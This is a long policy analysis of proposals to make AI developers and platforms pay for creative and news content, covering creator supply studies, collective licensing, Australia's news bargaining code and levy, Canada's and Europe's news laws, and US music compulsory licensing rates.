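Peukert cites four studies of stock-photo platforms and says all found similar effects, with falls of around 20% in three of them. But the studies cover several kinds of site, the measured falls differ, and only one isolates the use of people's works for training.

That study is *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024). Unsplash is a website where about 360,000 contributors have posted some 6 million pictures, mostly free for anyone to use. In August 2020 it released a set of 25,000 pictures that companies could use to train commercial AI. The researchers compared contributors with and without pictures in the set, before and after the release. In the May 2025 version of the paper, the affected contributors left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about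 40%, twice the figure in Peukert's summary. Professional photographers cut back more than amateurs, and people with several pictures in the set cut back almost twice as much as people with one. The effect also grew about two years after the release, when image generators became widely known. These patterns suggest that contributors were protecting their income.

Unsplash chose nature pictures that its editors had already picked out, so the comparison is not a randomised experiment. A bigger problem is that Peukert and colleagues found no matching fall on Instagram for a subsample of contributors, so these photographers seem to have kept taking pictures but stopped giving them to Unsplash. That hurts Unsplash and anyone who trains on its pictures, but it does not show that fewer photographs are being taken. The study also cannot show what payment would do, because it did not compare paid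 with unpaid contributors.

The other studies mostly measure competition from AI. According to Peukert and colleagues, Lin found a 22% fall in publications on the art site DeviantArt after it added a tool that generated pictures. Artists may have objected to the AI training, the new competition or the site's management. Huang and colleagues studied two Asian platforms. Activity fell on Lofter when it introduced AI tools. When Graffiti Kingdom banned AI, activity rose among artists who stayed but fell among those with copyright concerns.

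*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) has the best design of this group. In December 2022 a large stock-image marketplace began to accept AI-generated images for some search terms but not others, which created a comparison group. Human-made images fell by around 800 a month, and non-AI artists left at a rate of around 23%. Total sales still rose by 39%, because buyers liked the AI images. Based on the paper's other figures, the starting level was about 6,300 images a month, so the fall in human production was closer to 13% than to the 20% in Peukert's summary. According to a later abstract, on the page for the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), human artists also moved into niches.

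*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, a study of Pixiv, a Japanese site for manga-style art, similarly found that illustrators uploaded less and viewers bookmarked their work less after a popular image generator appeared. Comic artists, who must keep the same style across a sequence of pictures, were less affected. In both cases artists lost customers or attention to AI pictures. If a law made developers pay for training, royalties might help some artists carry on, but they would still have to compete with those pictures.

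Some artists may even gain. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) examined a Chinese platform where customers commission art, and reported that prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%, mostly to the benefit of established artists. These can't all be ordinary percentages, because a 64% price cut with 121% more orders would reduce revenue by about a fifth. The price and order changes nearly sum to the revenue change, which suggests that the figures are changes in logarithms. If so, prices roughly halved, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%. AI therefore reduced output on some sites and expanded the market on another, so its overall effect on creative work is hard to determine.

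For news, the available figures measure readership rather than the number of articles. Peukert cites an early study in which total traffic to American news sites stayed stable, relative to European sites, after Google introduced AI summaries in the United States but not yet in Europe. But Stanciuc (2026), in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*, reports that Google sent a third fewer visitors to more than 2,500 sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. The two findings may be compatible, because search is only one source of traffic and the second figure covers a later period. Publishers who lose readers this way lose them to retrieval and summaries, so a payment for training alone would not address the cause.

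Even if unpaid use does reduce supply, the argument supports paying only for new works, because a royalty on a novel from 1990 can't affect whether it was written. Peukert accepts this and notes that longer copyright terms for existing works have raised prices while leading to little or no new work. Composers in parts of Italy, however, wrote more and better operas after Napoleon's rule introduced copyright there. So people do respond to money, but a payment scheme has to get it to those who make new work, and publishers and other intermediaries often keep a large share.

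### Collective licences without compulsion

Opponents of compulsion can argue that the market is only a few years old and is already dealing with the problems of scale and bargaining power. Their best example is the Internet Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that grew out of RSL. It had about 1,500 media members when the Reuters Institute described it earlier in 2026. Seyfferth (2026), in *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde des Lizenzkollektivs ILC*, counts more than 3,000 media brands at its launch in November.

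The collective's first customer is Yahoo, which pays a blanket fee for using members' content in its AI search engine, Scout. The amount is secret, but *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that it is tied to revenue, so a new company with few sales would pay little. The collective divides the money according to how Yahoo uses each publisher's work and whether it gives credit. In an example quoted by the journalism site Nieman Lab (Deck, 2026), a product that uses an article to check a fact might pay its publisher less than one that displays detailed election results and names the source. Members can still sign their own deals. The arrangement therefore gives a small publisher much of what a statutory licence promises, while preserving its right to refuse.

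Other groups are working on other parts of the problem:

- The News/Media Alliance has negotiated collective deals with two AI start-ups, ProRata and Bria. Its president told Digiday that a shared template spares the two sides numerous meetings.
- In Britain, smaller magazine publishers can join a collective AI licence through the Copyright Licensing Agency, a collecting society. Press Gazette reports that a second society, NLA Media Access, is considering a scheme of its own.
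- Microsoft has planned a marketplace that pays publishers when AI products use their content, with its own Copilot assistant as the first buyer, according to the journalism magazine CJR.
- Businesses that run private AI systems want reliable content for them, and Digiday sees this as a new source of royalties for small publishers.

SPUR is a coalition of news organisations founded in February 2026 by the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian and others. Its more than 80 members, in over 20 countries, each make their own licensing deals rather than licensing through SPUR. In October it launched a technical standard for recording when an AI system retrieves, uses, cites or displays an article, and for sending those records to the publisher. This addresses a weakness in the market, because publishers now negotiate without knowing how often AI companies use their work.

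Separate contracts also reveal differences in value that a single official rate would hide. A news agency's live feed and a ten-year-old recipe are worth very different amounts, and buyers and sellers can judge the difference better than a tribunal can. If they get a price wrong, the contract expires in a few years, whereas a bad statute may last for decades. Brookings draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, arguing that prices, fees and habits which form now will be hard to change once they become normal. Which risk is greater depends partly on how many owners the voluntary schemes eventually reach.

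Collective licensing deals have so far reached few of the leading model developers. Yahoo pays for content under such a deal, but only for AI search, and it is not a leading developer. One would expect collective licensing to succeed first in search, because publishers can withhold new articles from a search engine. No comparable deal covers the training of a leading general-purpose model. The consultancy Mather Economics used a model to estimate that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, Guaglione reports, but no leading developer has announced a deal on anything like those terms.

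### What the American and British governments favour

In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office advised letting the licensing market develop without government intervention. It was open to a targeted measure, such as an extended collective licence, for kinds of work where the market was shown to have failed. The Office assumed that at least some training needs permission. But the Justice Department has since sided with OpenAI, and if the courts do too, non-intervention will favour the AI companies, because they won't need the licences that owners hoped to sell.

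In Britain, a House of Lords committee recommended that the government rule out any new copyright exception for training and instead strengthen licensing, transparency and enforcement. The government did not rule one out. Its March 2026 report concluded that it should not intervene in the licensing market "at this stage", according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its (previously) preferred proposal*, but also listed a broad exception combined with a statutory licence or levy for further consideration. Britain has therefore postponed a decision on compulsory payment. 88% of respondents to the government's consultation wanted the law to require licences in all cases, though people with a stake in the outcome are the most likely to respond.

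British newspapers have since focused on a more modest demand. In October 2026 the heads of eight national titles asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill that would require crawlers to disclose their operator and purpose. Websites could then block crawlers whose owners won't pay, Tobitt (2026) explains in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*. The bill is unlikely to pass without government support because Damian Hinds, who introduced it in June, is a backbench Conservative. In the United States, around 300 publishers asked Congress in September to ban disguised crawlers, Stanciuc reports. Disclosure and blocking would help publishers negotiate voluntary deals for retrieval, but they come too late for articles that companies have already copied.

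### How an expected statutory rate can stop deals

Proposing a statutory licence could damage the voluntary market before any law passes. Suppose a publisher and a developer would otherwise agree on $2 million for the right to train on an archive. A government then announces that a tribunal will set the price in two years. The developer expects the tribunal to choose $1 million, so it won't pay much more than that now. The publisher expects $3 million and won't accept much less. Both therefore prefer to wait rather than make a deal.

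Waiting is easier for a developer that already holds a copy of the archive, or thinks it may lawfully train on one in the meantime, than for a company that needs today's news for retrieval. Both sides also have a tactical reason to hold back from a deal, because a tribunal may treat existing contracts as evidence of a fair price. A developer that pays one publisher generously could raise the rate it later owes to everyone, and a publisher that accepts a low offer could lower that rate.

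The effect of compulsion on voluntary deals depends on its form. Brookings favours a statutory licence that publishers can leave to make their own deals. A developer could not count on getting a valuable archive at the official rate, because its owner might opt out. The rate would therefore act mainly as a minimum for owners who stay in. A duty to bargain backed by arbitration can instead hasten deals, because a company may sign to avoid the arbitrator.

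There is little direct evidence of how large the chilling effect is. In India, OpenAI signed deals with the two largest newspaper groups after a government committee had proposed a statutory licence, so the proposal evidently did not stop every negotiation. OpenAI signed even though it had been fighting ANI in court over whether it needed permission at all. But the proposed licence was for training, and a company that wants current Indian news for its chatbot would have reason to sign regardless.

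## News payment laws in Australia, Canada and Europe

Australia has the longest experience of using a duty to bargain against technology companies. Its News Media Bargaining Code became law in March 2021, and within about a year Google and Meta had signed more than 30 contracts with Australian news businesses. They signed to avoid arbitration, before the government had formally applied the Code to any company. Meta later realized it could avoid arbitration by carrying no news, and it stopped paying.

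### How the Australian code works

The Code places no duty on a company until Australia's Treasurer designates it. The Treasurer must consider whether the company has much more bargaining power than Australian news businesses, and whether it already supports the industry through commercial deals. Parliament added the second factor in February 2021, after Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week. This meant a company could hope to avoid designation by voluntarily paying enough publishers.

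Once Australia's Treasurer has designated a platform, a registered news business can require it to negotiate. To register, a business must have yearly revenue above A$150,000 and pass tests of content, audience and professional standards. Both sides must bargain in good faith. If they have not agreed on payment after three months, they go to mediation for about two months. If that fails, an arbitration panel sets the price.

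The panel considers what the news is worth to the platform, what the platform's distribution is worth to the publisher, what the journalism costs to produce, and whether a payment would place an undue burden on the platform. It must accept one of the two final offers without changing it, unless it finds that neither is in the public interest.

### Why final offers move towards each other

An ordinary arbitrator may choose any figure and is often tempted to split the difference. If a platform offers 5 and a publisher demands 30, the midpoint is 17.5. If the publisher demands 50 instead, the midpoint rises to 27.5, so the publisher has a reason to exaggerate.

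Final-offer arbitration, which American baseball has used for players' salaries since 1974, makes exaggeration risky. Suppose the arbitrator privately thinks 15 is fair, the platform offers 5 and the publisher demands 30. The arbitrator picks 5 because it is closer to 15. The publisher would have won with a demand of 24, which is 9 away from 15, while the platform's offer is 10 away. A platform that expects a demand of 24 should raise its offer to 7, which is only 8 away and wins. Each side therefore has a reason to be a little more moderate than the other.

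In practice neither side knows the arbitrator's figure. Suppose both think it equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 20, and the platform offers 10. The publisher does best by demanding 20, which wins half the time and averages 15. A demand of 24 wins only if the arbitrator's figure is above 17, which happens three times in ten, and averages 14.2. A demand of 18 wins more often than 20 but averages 14.8. The same reasoning leads the platform to offer 10. Each side then faces an even chance of 10 or 20, and if both dislike risk they will settle near 15 before the hearing.

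The offers stay further apart when the arbitrator is harder to predict. If the fair figure could be anything from 0 to 30, then by the same calculation the platform offers 0 and the publisher demands 30. This is a problem for AI because few training licences have public prices, so an arbitrator would have little evidence of a fair figure. Earlier awards would help, but the Australian Code has produced none because it has never led to an arbitration.

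### The deals, and Meta's exit

The Australian Treasury reported in a November 2025 consultation paper that Meta had signed 13 of the 30-odd agreements. It cited press estimates that all the deals together were worth A$200 million to A$250 million a year, including about A$70 million from Meta, but it could not verify the figures because the contracts are secret. A government review in 2022 concluded that the companies were highly unlikely to have signed without the Code. Rod Sims, who ran the competition regulator when it designed the Code, wrote in The Guardian that publishers had received around A$1 billion in total.

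The recipients included News Corp, Nine and the public broadcaster ABC, which hired more than 50 regional journalists. Sims says that nearly all publishers got deals. But Meta turned down SBS, the other public broadcaster, and The Conversation, a site that publishes articles by academics, although Google paid both. Neither could take Meta to arbitration, because the Treasurer had not designated Meta. When a government uses designation only as a threat, a company that has signed enough contracts to feel safe can choose which publishers to leave out.

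In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. In a Senate speech, *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate*, Henderson (2026) accused Meta of breaking the law by abandoning its obligations. But the Code imposed no obligations on a company unless the government had designated it, and Meta was letting fixed-term contracts expire. The government could have designated Meta at that point, but Meta could then have removed news from Facebook and Instagram, leaving the arbitrators nothing to price. That threat was credible because Meta had already removed news in Canada.

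Henderson, an opposition senator, would have preferred to amend the Code to treat a platform as carrying news whether or not it did, an idea she credits to Sims. Arbitration would have remained possible, but the arbitrators would have had to set a price for news the platform no longer carried.

### Canada's Online News Act

Canada's parliament passed its own version, the Online News Act, in June 2023. The Act also imposes a duty to bargain backed by final-offer arbitration, but it depends less on a minister's decision. It covers any platform that meets its criteria, though a platform can win an exemption by reaching fair agreements with a range of news businesses. The duty to bargain is separate from copyright. According to a statement in the parliamentary record at openparliament.ca (2022), the bill addressed what follows if a platform fails to bargain, not whether it infringes copyright.

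Google and Meta both said they would block news in Canada, as UTS's *Scraping AI for dollars* (2023) recorded. Meta did so from August 2023, but Google negotiated with the government and agreed in November to pay C$100 million a year, rising with inflation, to a single collective that shares it among news businesses. In return, Google received a five-year exemption from bargaining with them one by one. Under the regulations, 63% of the money goes to newspapers and online outlets, up to 30% to private broadcasters and up to 7% to the public broadcaster, CBC. Officials had earlier estimated that Google would owe about C$172 million under the draft rules, so its threat to block news saved it a good deal of money.

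*Old News, New Reality* (2024), by the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, examined the effects of Meta's block on news in Canada. Canadian outlets lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. They did not make up the loss on other social networks, and their total engagement fell by 43%. Local outlets had depended on Facebook more than national ones, and about 30% of local outlets stopped posting on social media. Fewer than one in four Canadians knew that Meta was blocking news.

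These figures measure engagement, not revenue or readership, so they cannot show how many outlets closed because of the block. They are still a bad sign for small papers that relied on Facebook to reach local readers. Meta seems to have lost much less. Reuters reported in the block's first month that third-party data showed no noticeable fall in Canadians' use of Facebook. People also got round the block by posting screenshots of articles, so some news stayed on Facebook without the links that had brought visitors to publishers' sites.

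### Spain, Germany and France

In 2014 Spain passed a law that let news aggregators show short extracts without permission but required them to pay publishers through a collecting society. Publishers could not waive the payment. Spain included this rule because of what had happened in Germany, where publishers gained a right to charge in 2013 but most then let Google use their extracts for free because they wanted the traffic. Google News carried no advertising in Spain, and Google closed the Spanish edition in December 2014, before the law took effect.

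Calzada and Gil's *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (2020) found that the closure of Google News in Spain cut daily visits to Spanish news sites by between 8% and 14%, and that smaller sites lost more. Athey, Mobius and Pal's *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (2021) tracked individual users' browsing and found that people who had used Google News read about 20% less news after it closed. Most of the lost traffic had gone to small publishers, while large publishers saw no significant change. Google News returned to Spain in 2022, after a new law allowed publishers to negotiate for themselves.

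A small Spanish site that valued its visitors more than the fee could still legally charge only the official price. A fee that nobody can waive keeps publishers from undercutting one another, but in Spain it also kept many small publishers from offering the low price they needed.

France instead used competition law to make Google negotiate with publishers. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive gave press publishers a right over online uses of their articles, and Google told French publishers that it would show extracts only if they charged nothing. In April 2020 the French competition authority ordered Google to negotiate payment in good faith and to keep displaying the articles during the talks, so Google could not use the threat of removing them to bargain. The authority fined Google €500 million in 2021 for disobeying the order. It fined Google another €250 million in 2024, partly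 for using publishers' articles in its AI chatbot, then called Bard, without telling them. A competition authority can impose such an order only on a company that dominates its market, as Google does in search but no AI developer yet clearly does in chatbots.

### Australia's levy on platforms with or without news

Australia's News Bargaining Incentive is a levy with an offset. Platforms owe the levy whether or not they carry news, so they cannot avoid it by withdrawing news from their services. Both houses of Parliament passed the measure on 20 August 2026.

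Reports of the rate differ because it changed several times. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, describes the changes in *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026). The government first proposed 2.25% of a company's total Australian revenue. In August it narrowed the base to digital advertising revenue and raised the rate to 2.5%, and a last-minute amendment raised it to 2.75%. Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, still gave 2.5% on the day the bills passed, but the law firm JWS confirms that the final legislation sets the rate at 2.75%.

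To owe the charge, a company must pass the A$250 million threshold for advertising revenue and run either a social media service with over 5 million monthly Australian users or a search engine with over 10 million. Google, Meta, TikTok and Microsoft's LinkedIn are expected to qualify. Each dollar they spend on deals earns a credit of $1.50, or $2 if the publisher is a small or medium business. The spending with the required eight news groups must be new, and no single group's deal can cancel more than a quarter of the charge.

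A platform with A$2 billion of Australian advertising revenue in the relevant year would face a charge of A$55 million. A deal with any one publisher could cancel at most A$13.75 million of that charge. If the publisher is large, a deal worth about A$9.2 million is enough to cancel that maximum.

| What the platform does | Paid to publishers | Charge still owed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs no deals | A$0 | A$55m | A$55m |
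| Signs seven deals worth A$30m | A$30m | A$55m | A$85m |
| Signs eight equal deals with large publishers | A$36.7m | A$0 | A$36.7m |
| Signs three large deals at the ceiling and five small ones | A$34.4m | A$0 | A$34.4m |
| Signs eight equal deals with small publishers | A$27.5m | A$0 | A$27.5m |

Tax widens the gap between the charge and the cost of deals. The platform can normally deduct payments for content from its taxable profit, but the Australian Taxation Office notes that it cannot deduct the charge. At Australia's 30% company tax rate, the A$34.4 million of deals would cost the platform about A$24 million after tax, less than half the charge.

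A platform that signs only seven of the eight required deals gets no credit for any of them. The eighth publisher probably can't hold out for a high price, because the platform needs only one more deal and has dozens of small publishers to choose from.

If a platform pays the charge instead, the money goes to newsrooms under a second law, the News Journalism Payments Act. UTS (2026), a Sydney university whose Centre for Media Transition follows the scheme, describes how the money is divided. The national news agency AAP gets 5%, and another 5% funds grants to organisations with revenue under A$150,000. The remaining 90% goes to registered news businesses based on how many full-time editorial workers they employ. Reporters, editors and some freelancers count, but presenters and opinion writers do not. Each worker counts as 1.2 if the business is small or medium-sized, is regional or serves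 a diverse community. Recipients must maintain their editorial staff numbers over the following year.

Under these rules, A$2.75 million of the platform's A$55 million would go to AAP, another A$2.75 million would go to small grants, and the remaining A$49.5 million would be shared out by headcount. If there were 5,000 eligible workers after weighting, each would bring in A$9,900. A country newspaper with ten reporters would count as having twelve and receive about A$119,000.

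That newspaper's bargaining position depends heavily on what other publishers do. It collects its A$119,000 if no one signs a deal, but it gets nothing if eight bigger companies sign deals that cancel the platform's whole charge, because the platform then pays nothing into the fund. Each publisher therefore has a reason to sign early and accept a low price, since the platform might otherwise make its eight deals with others.

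It is too early to tell how the platforms will respond. The charge applies retroactively to reporting periods that began in January 2025, when some platforms had few deals that could reduce it. According to the Australian Government, a deal must be final before a company's reporting period ends to reduce the charge for that period. The fund may therefore be large in its first year and nearly empty afterwards.

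### Objections to the levy

In the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Sally Sara, RN Breakfast, ABC Radio* (2026), the interviewer quoted Meta's description of the proposal as "Nothing more than a digital services tax". Daniel Mulino, the assistant treasurer, replied that the government wanted deals and would pass on any money it collected. That is a fair account of the purpose, but the charge is still a tax, because the tax office collects it and even a platform with no news owes it.

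The trade objection is more serious for Australia. CCIA argues that the law gives companies a tax advantage for buying from Australian news businesses, and that Australia's free trade agreement with the United States forbids such conditions. After the law passed, a Republican-linked group asked the Trump administration to open a trade investigation. In the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, Afternoon Briefing, ABC* (2026), Mulino answered that the charge applies to any platform over the thresholds, wherever it is based, including TikTok. This answers the complaint about the platforms' nationality better than the complaint about favouring Australian news businesses. UTS had argued for a simple tax, with the government distributing the revenue fairly and no deal-making, and suspects that American objections contributed to the more complicated design.

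Smaller publishers have complained that the scheme favours large ones. The April draft required only four deals. In early August the government raised the number to six and lowered the cap on how much of the charge deals with any one publisher could cancel, from 25% to about 17%. Nine and News Corp objected that the lower cap undervalued the companies employing the most journalists, and the government restored the 25% cap within days, as AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) reports. The final scheme requires at least eight deals, a partial concession to the other publishers.

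The fund has a similar bias. Several submissions proposed barring publishers with platform deals from drawing on it, but the law does not do so. Groups representing small local outlets told the government that the A$150,000 revenue test shut out new and very local publications, MLex reported. They received a grants programme worth a twentieth of the fund. Independents and Greens tried to enlarge it but failed. However, the double credit, which had no equivalent in the 2021 Code, makes a small publisher's content the cheapest way for platforms to cancel the charge. Whether small publishers benefit probably depends on whether platforms care more about cost or about having well-known mastheads.

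Publishers' dependence on platforms and government is harder to measure. Australian newsrooms lost about A$70 million a year when Meta stopped paying them, and under the levy the platforms still decide which publishers get contracts. When platforms pay into the fund instead, some of that power moves to ministers, who can change the weightings by regulation and define which communities count as diverse. A newspaper might then hesitate to criticise its largest customer or the minister who sets its weighting. A formula based on headcount leaves much less room for favouritism than discretionary grants, which is a good reason to prefer it, but it pays the same for a court reporter as for someone who rewrites press releases.

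### Whether an AI developer could drop the news

Meta could leave because Facebook's users come mainly for posts by other people. For an AI company, the answer differs between training and retrieval.

A developer that faced a fee for training on Australian newspapers could leave them out of its next model's training data. The model would still learn about Australia from encyclopaedias, government documents and foreign newspapers. It might be somewhat worse at Australian politics or slang, but a general-purpose model sold worldwide would lose few customers over that. A duty to bargain would therefore give publishers little leverage over future training. It could give them more leverage over past training, but only if the law applied the duty to models already on sale.

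Dropping the news is riskier for retrieval, because a competitor that pays for today's papers will give better answers about today's news. Enders Analysis' *AI, press and licensing* judged that publishers' bargaining position is strongest on up-to-date material. An early Reuters Institute study found that ChatGPT's answers about news depended heavily on whether news sites had blocked it. An assistant that searches the web is more like Google than Facebook, and the two companies' choices in Canada fit this pattern. Google, whose users expect a search to find the news, kept carrying news and paid for it, while Meta dropped it.

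Even if every commercial newspaper demanded payment, an AI assistant could still use public broadcasters, official statements and foreign coverage, and it could repeat facts, which copyright doesn't protect. A developer may well find that a few good sources cover most of its users' questions, and drop the rest.

Publishers also have less to fear from an AI company's withdrawal. Spanish and Canadian publishers suffered because Google News and Facebook had been sending them readers, whereas AI training sends them none. ChatGPT linked to the outlet in 82% of its news-like answers in the Reuters Institute's study, but 72% of the answers linked only to the homepage. A publisher that loses a chatbot's traffic may lose very little, and might even gain if some users visit its site instead. So a publisher can defy an AI developer's threat to withdraw more readily than a Canadian local paper could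 defy Meta's.

Google's AI summaries appear inside the search engine that publishers depend on. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' work for these summaries without paying, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in search, according to *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (Jensen, 2026). European publishers filed their own complaint in February 2026, asking among other things for a fair licensing and payment framework.

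An AI developer could not avoid a charge like Australia's by dropping news. Australia's government argues that platforms took the advertising revenue that used to pay for journalism and should return some of it. But a chatbot company that sells subscriptions did not take that revenue, so charging it would need a different justification, such as publishers' lost readers or past copying.

### Why the Australian law leaves out chatbots

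Like the April draft, the final Act excludes search services that run solely or primarily on large language models. OpenAI therefore owes nothing for ChatGPT, but Google's advertising revenue still counts when an AI summary appears at the top of the page.

Mulino gave a procedural reason in April, saying the attorney-general was already dealing with AI through copyright reform. In August, in the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Melissa Clarke, AM, ABC Radio National* (2026), he added that the government was "leaning in on AI more broadly". A written statement that the Australian Treasury released under freedom of information law gives an economic reason for keeping the scope narrow. The scheme is for "unavoidable trading partners" with much more bargaining power than news businesses. That describes Google and Facebook well, but a publisher can refuse to deal with OpenAI and keep nearly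 all its readers, at least for now.

James Meese, a media scholar at RMIT University in Melbourne, calls the omission a "missed opportunity" in *‘Do it once, do it right’* (2026), an article from PIJI, which promotes public interest journalism. He thinks generative AI threatens publishers more than social media does, because it presents the news itself instead of linking to it, but he sees a case for taking time to get the law right. Rita Matulionyte, a law professor at Macquarie University, thinks the government's plan to present copyright legislation in early 2027 is unrealistically fast.

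The word "primarily" may cause problems before then. Google is steadily building language models into its search engine, and it could eventually argue that the whole service runs primarily on them and falls outside the Act. The government would presumably resist, but the law as JWS summarises it sets no percentage or other test for what counts as "primarily".

The levy may still fund AI licences. According to JWS, spending counts if it supports a publisher's news production or relates to news that the platform's group makes available online. Its description doesn't mention any requirement that the contract exclude AI. Google could offer a newspaper A$5 million, ask for training rights in the same contract and cancel A$7.5 million of its charge. A publisher worried about missing out on one of the eight deals might agree. OpenAI would pay the full price for the same rights, so a law that leaves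 out chatbots could give Google an advantage in building them.

### Proposals to extend these laws to AI

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. In April 2026, its parliamentary assembly's culture committee put forward a draft resolution with a report by the Danish member Mogens Jensen. The draft proposes final-offer arbitration for AI. Either side could ask a national ministry for binding arbitration if the other refused to negotiate or broke off talks, or if the talks seemed unlikely to succeed. The draft also calls on member states to make AI companies disclose their training data, and to presume that a commercial system has used copyrighted works if its provider does not comply. The draft is not law, and even if the full assembly adopts it, it will only recommend action to governments.

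Jensen makes a good argument for speed. News loses its value within days and a lawsuit takes years, so a publisher that wins in court may already have lost revenue it can't get back. Arbitration could take only months. The disclosure rules matter just as much, because a publisher can't make a sensible final offer without knowing how often an AI system uses its articles. The draft also says that copyright exceptions for text and data mining should not cover AI training. If a country adopted the arbitration but kept the exception, a developer could tell the arbitrator that it was already entitled to train for free, and an offer of zero might then be the more reasonable of the two.

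Arbitration works much better for a dispute between one large publisher and one developer than for millions of small copyright owners, who could use it only through a collective. Each hearing costs money, so separate hearings for every magazine would soon recreate the transaction costs that a licensing mandate is supposed to reduce.

Indonesia's parliament is considering a bill closer to Spain's old law. In *Indonesia's new copyright bill would force Google and Meta to pay*, Deck (2026) explains that platforms would owe publishers for links with previews, for extracts shown in AI search and for journalism used to train models. A state-run body would collect and distribute the money. A platform that refused to pay could lose its local business permit. Google, Meta and TikTok oppose the bill, and Meta's head of public policy in Indonesia told parliament that publishers could lose readers and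 advertising revenue.

The experience of Spain and Canada makes that warning credible for links and previews, since a platform could stop showing them and owe nothing further. The threat to business permits applies only to platforms that use news without paying. Leaving Indonesia, which has roughly 230 million internet users, would be costly, but a company can drop news and stay in the market, as Meta did in Canada. The training payment is more likely to continue after a company drops news if the payment covers models that developers have already trained.

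In the United States, supporters of the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a bill that would let publishers bargain jointly with large platforms, have argued that it already covers AI. Its text covers "accessing, crawling, and indexing" news, which they read as including the collection of training data. Public Knowledge, which opposes the bill, disputes that reading in *Is the JCPA Coming Back?* The dispute shows the risk of applying a law about links to model training, because a court would have to decide whether Congress meant to charge for training before any arbitrator could consider the price.

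## Music licences with prices set by public bodies

Australia's bargaining code never produced an official price for news, but American songwriters have had an official price for recordings of their songs since 1909. Judges or royalty boards have since set prices for radio, streaming and other uses of music. This history shows how an official price affects private bargaining and what happens to royalties when nobody can find their owner. It is a weaker guide to paying for AI training, because nobody can yet reliably measure what one song contributed to a model, whereas a streaming service can count plays.

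### Two cents a song

A player piano plays tunes automatically from a roll of punched paper. In *White-Smith v. Apollo* (1908), the US Supreme Court decided that copyright did not cover the rolls because, as Paul explains in *Punched Holes*, it did not regard the holes as a form of writing. Roll makers therefore owed composers nothing. A year later, Congress gave songwriters a right over "mechanical" copies of their songs, a category that came to include records.

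Congress also worried about monopoly, since one piano-roll maker, the Aeolian Company, had been signing exclusive contracts with music publishers. It therefore added a compulsory licence, which let anyone else record a song for two cents a copy once the songwriter had allowed one recording. Marybeth Peters, head of the US Copyright Office, told the Senate that this rate lasted until 1 January 1978 (*Statement of Marybeth Peters*, 2005).

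The official US consumer price index begins in 1913, when it averaged 9.9. By 1977 it averaged 60.6, so the two-cent royalty would have had to rise to about 12 cents to keep pace. In autumn 2026 the index stood at 337.5, which would make the original two cents about 68 cents. The rate for discs and downloads in 2027 will be 13.6 cents, or 2.62 cents a minute for songs longer than five minutes, according to Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026). Songwriters' incomes did not fall as steeply as the royalty's purchasing power, because people bought far more records and each song on an album earned two cents.

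The rate froze because Congress had written the number into the statute. In 1976 Congress gave a separate body the job of adjusting the rate, but the rate froze again at 9.1 cents from 2006 to 2022. It rose to 12 cents in 2023 and has followed inflation since. In July 2026 the Copyright Royalty Board (2026) published a proposed settlement that would continue this arrangement until 2032. An objection on The Trichordist (2026), an artists' rights blog, is that this preserves the existing structure instead of setting a new benchmark. Indexing stops inflation from eroding the rate further, but it does not restore the value the rate had already lost.

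Record companies seldom used the compulsory licence. Peters recalled that the Copyright Office received few of the required notices, except in the late 1960s, when tape pirates filed many in the hope that the licence would make their copies legal. Publishers and record companies made private deals instead, and the official rate capped the price in those deals. Suppose a song is worth six cents a copy to a record company and the official rate is two cents. The publisher might get four or five cents if there were no compulsory licence, but the company won't pay more than two when it can use the licence instead.

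Publishers could always accept less than the official rate. Record companies took advantage of this when they signed performers who wrote their own songs, adding contract clauses that cut the song royalty below that rate. In 1995 Congress stopped most new contracts from doing so for downloads. Similarly, developers would never pay more than a statutory rate for AI training, and copyright owners with little bargaining power might get less unless the law forbade discounts.

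The music licence still leaves songwriters some control. They can refuse permission for the first recording, and later performers may rearrange a song but not change its basic melody or fundamental character. A licence for AI training would probably offer neither protection, since a developer wants works in bulk and its model may recombine them in any way. The music licence also proved hard to remove. When the Copyright Office proposed abolishing it in 1961, publishers and composers defended it because they had grown used to it and feared disruption.

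### Streaming rates

Three Copyright Royalty Judges now set the official rates when the two sides can't agree. The Librarian of Congress appoints them for six-year terms, and one must know copyright law well and another must know economics well, according to the Copyright Royalty Board's *Recent Announcements* (2026). Their streaming rate covers the song (its words and music), which belongs to a songwriter or publisher. The recording usually belongs to a record label, which negotiates its own price and can refuse to license it.

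Music Business Worldwide's *Here’s exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want to* (2026) sets out the formula in force. For an ordinary paid subscription, a service calculates two amounts and owes the larger:

- 15.3% of its revenue, rising to 15.35% in 2027;
- 26.2% of what it pays record labels or $1.10 per subscriber, whichever is less.

It subtracts from this what it pays for the right to perform the songs publicly. The remainder is the mechanical royalty, which can't fall below 60 cents per subscriber.

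If a subscriber pays $12 a month and the service pays the labels $6.50 of it, the first calculation gives $1.84 and the second gives $1.10. The service owes the larger amount, $1.84. If the service cuts its price to $6 to win customers but still pays the labels $5, the first calculation gives 92 cents, so the service owes the $1.10 from the second. A licence for AI would need a similar minimum, because developers often give their products away or sell them at a loss.

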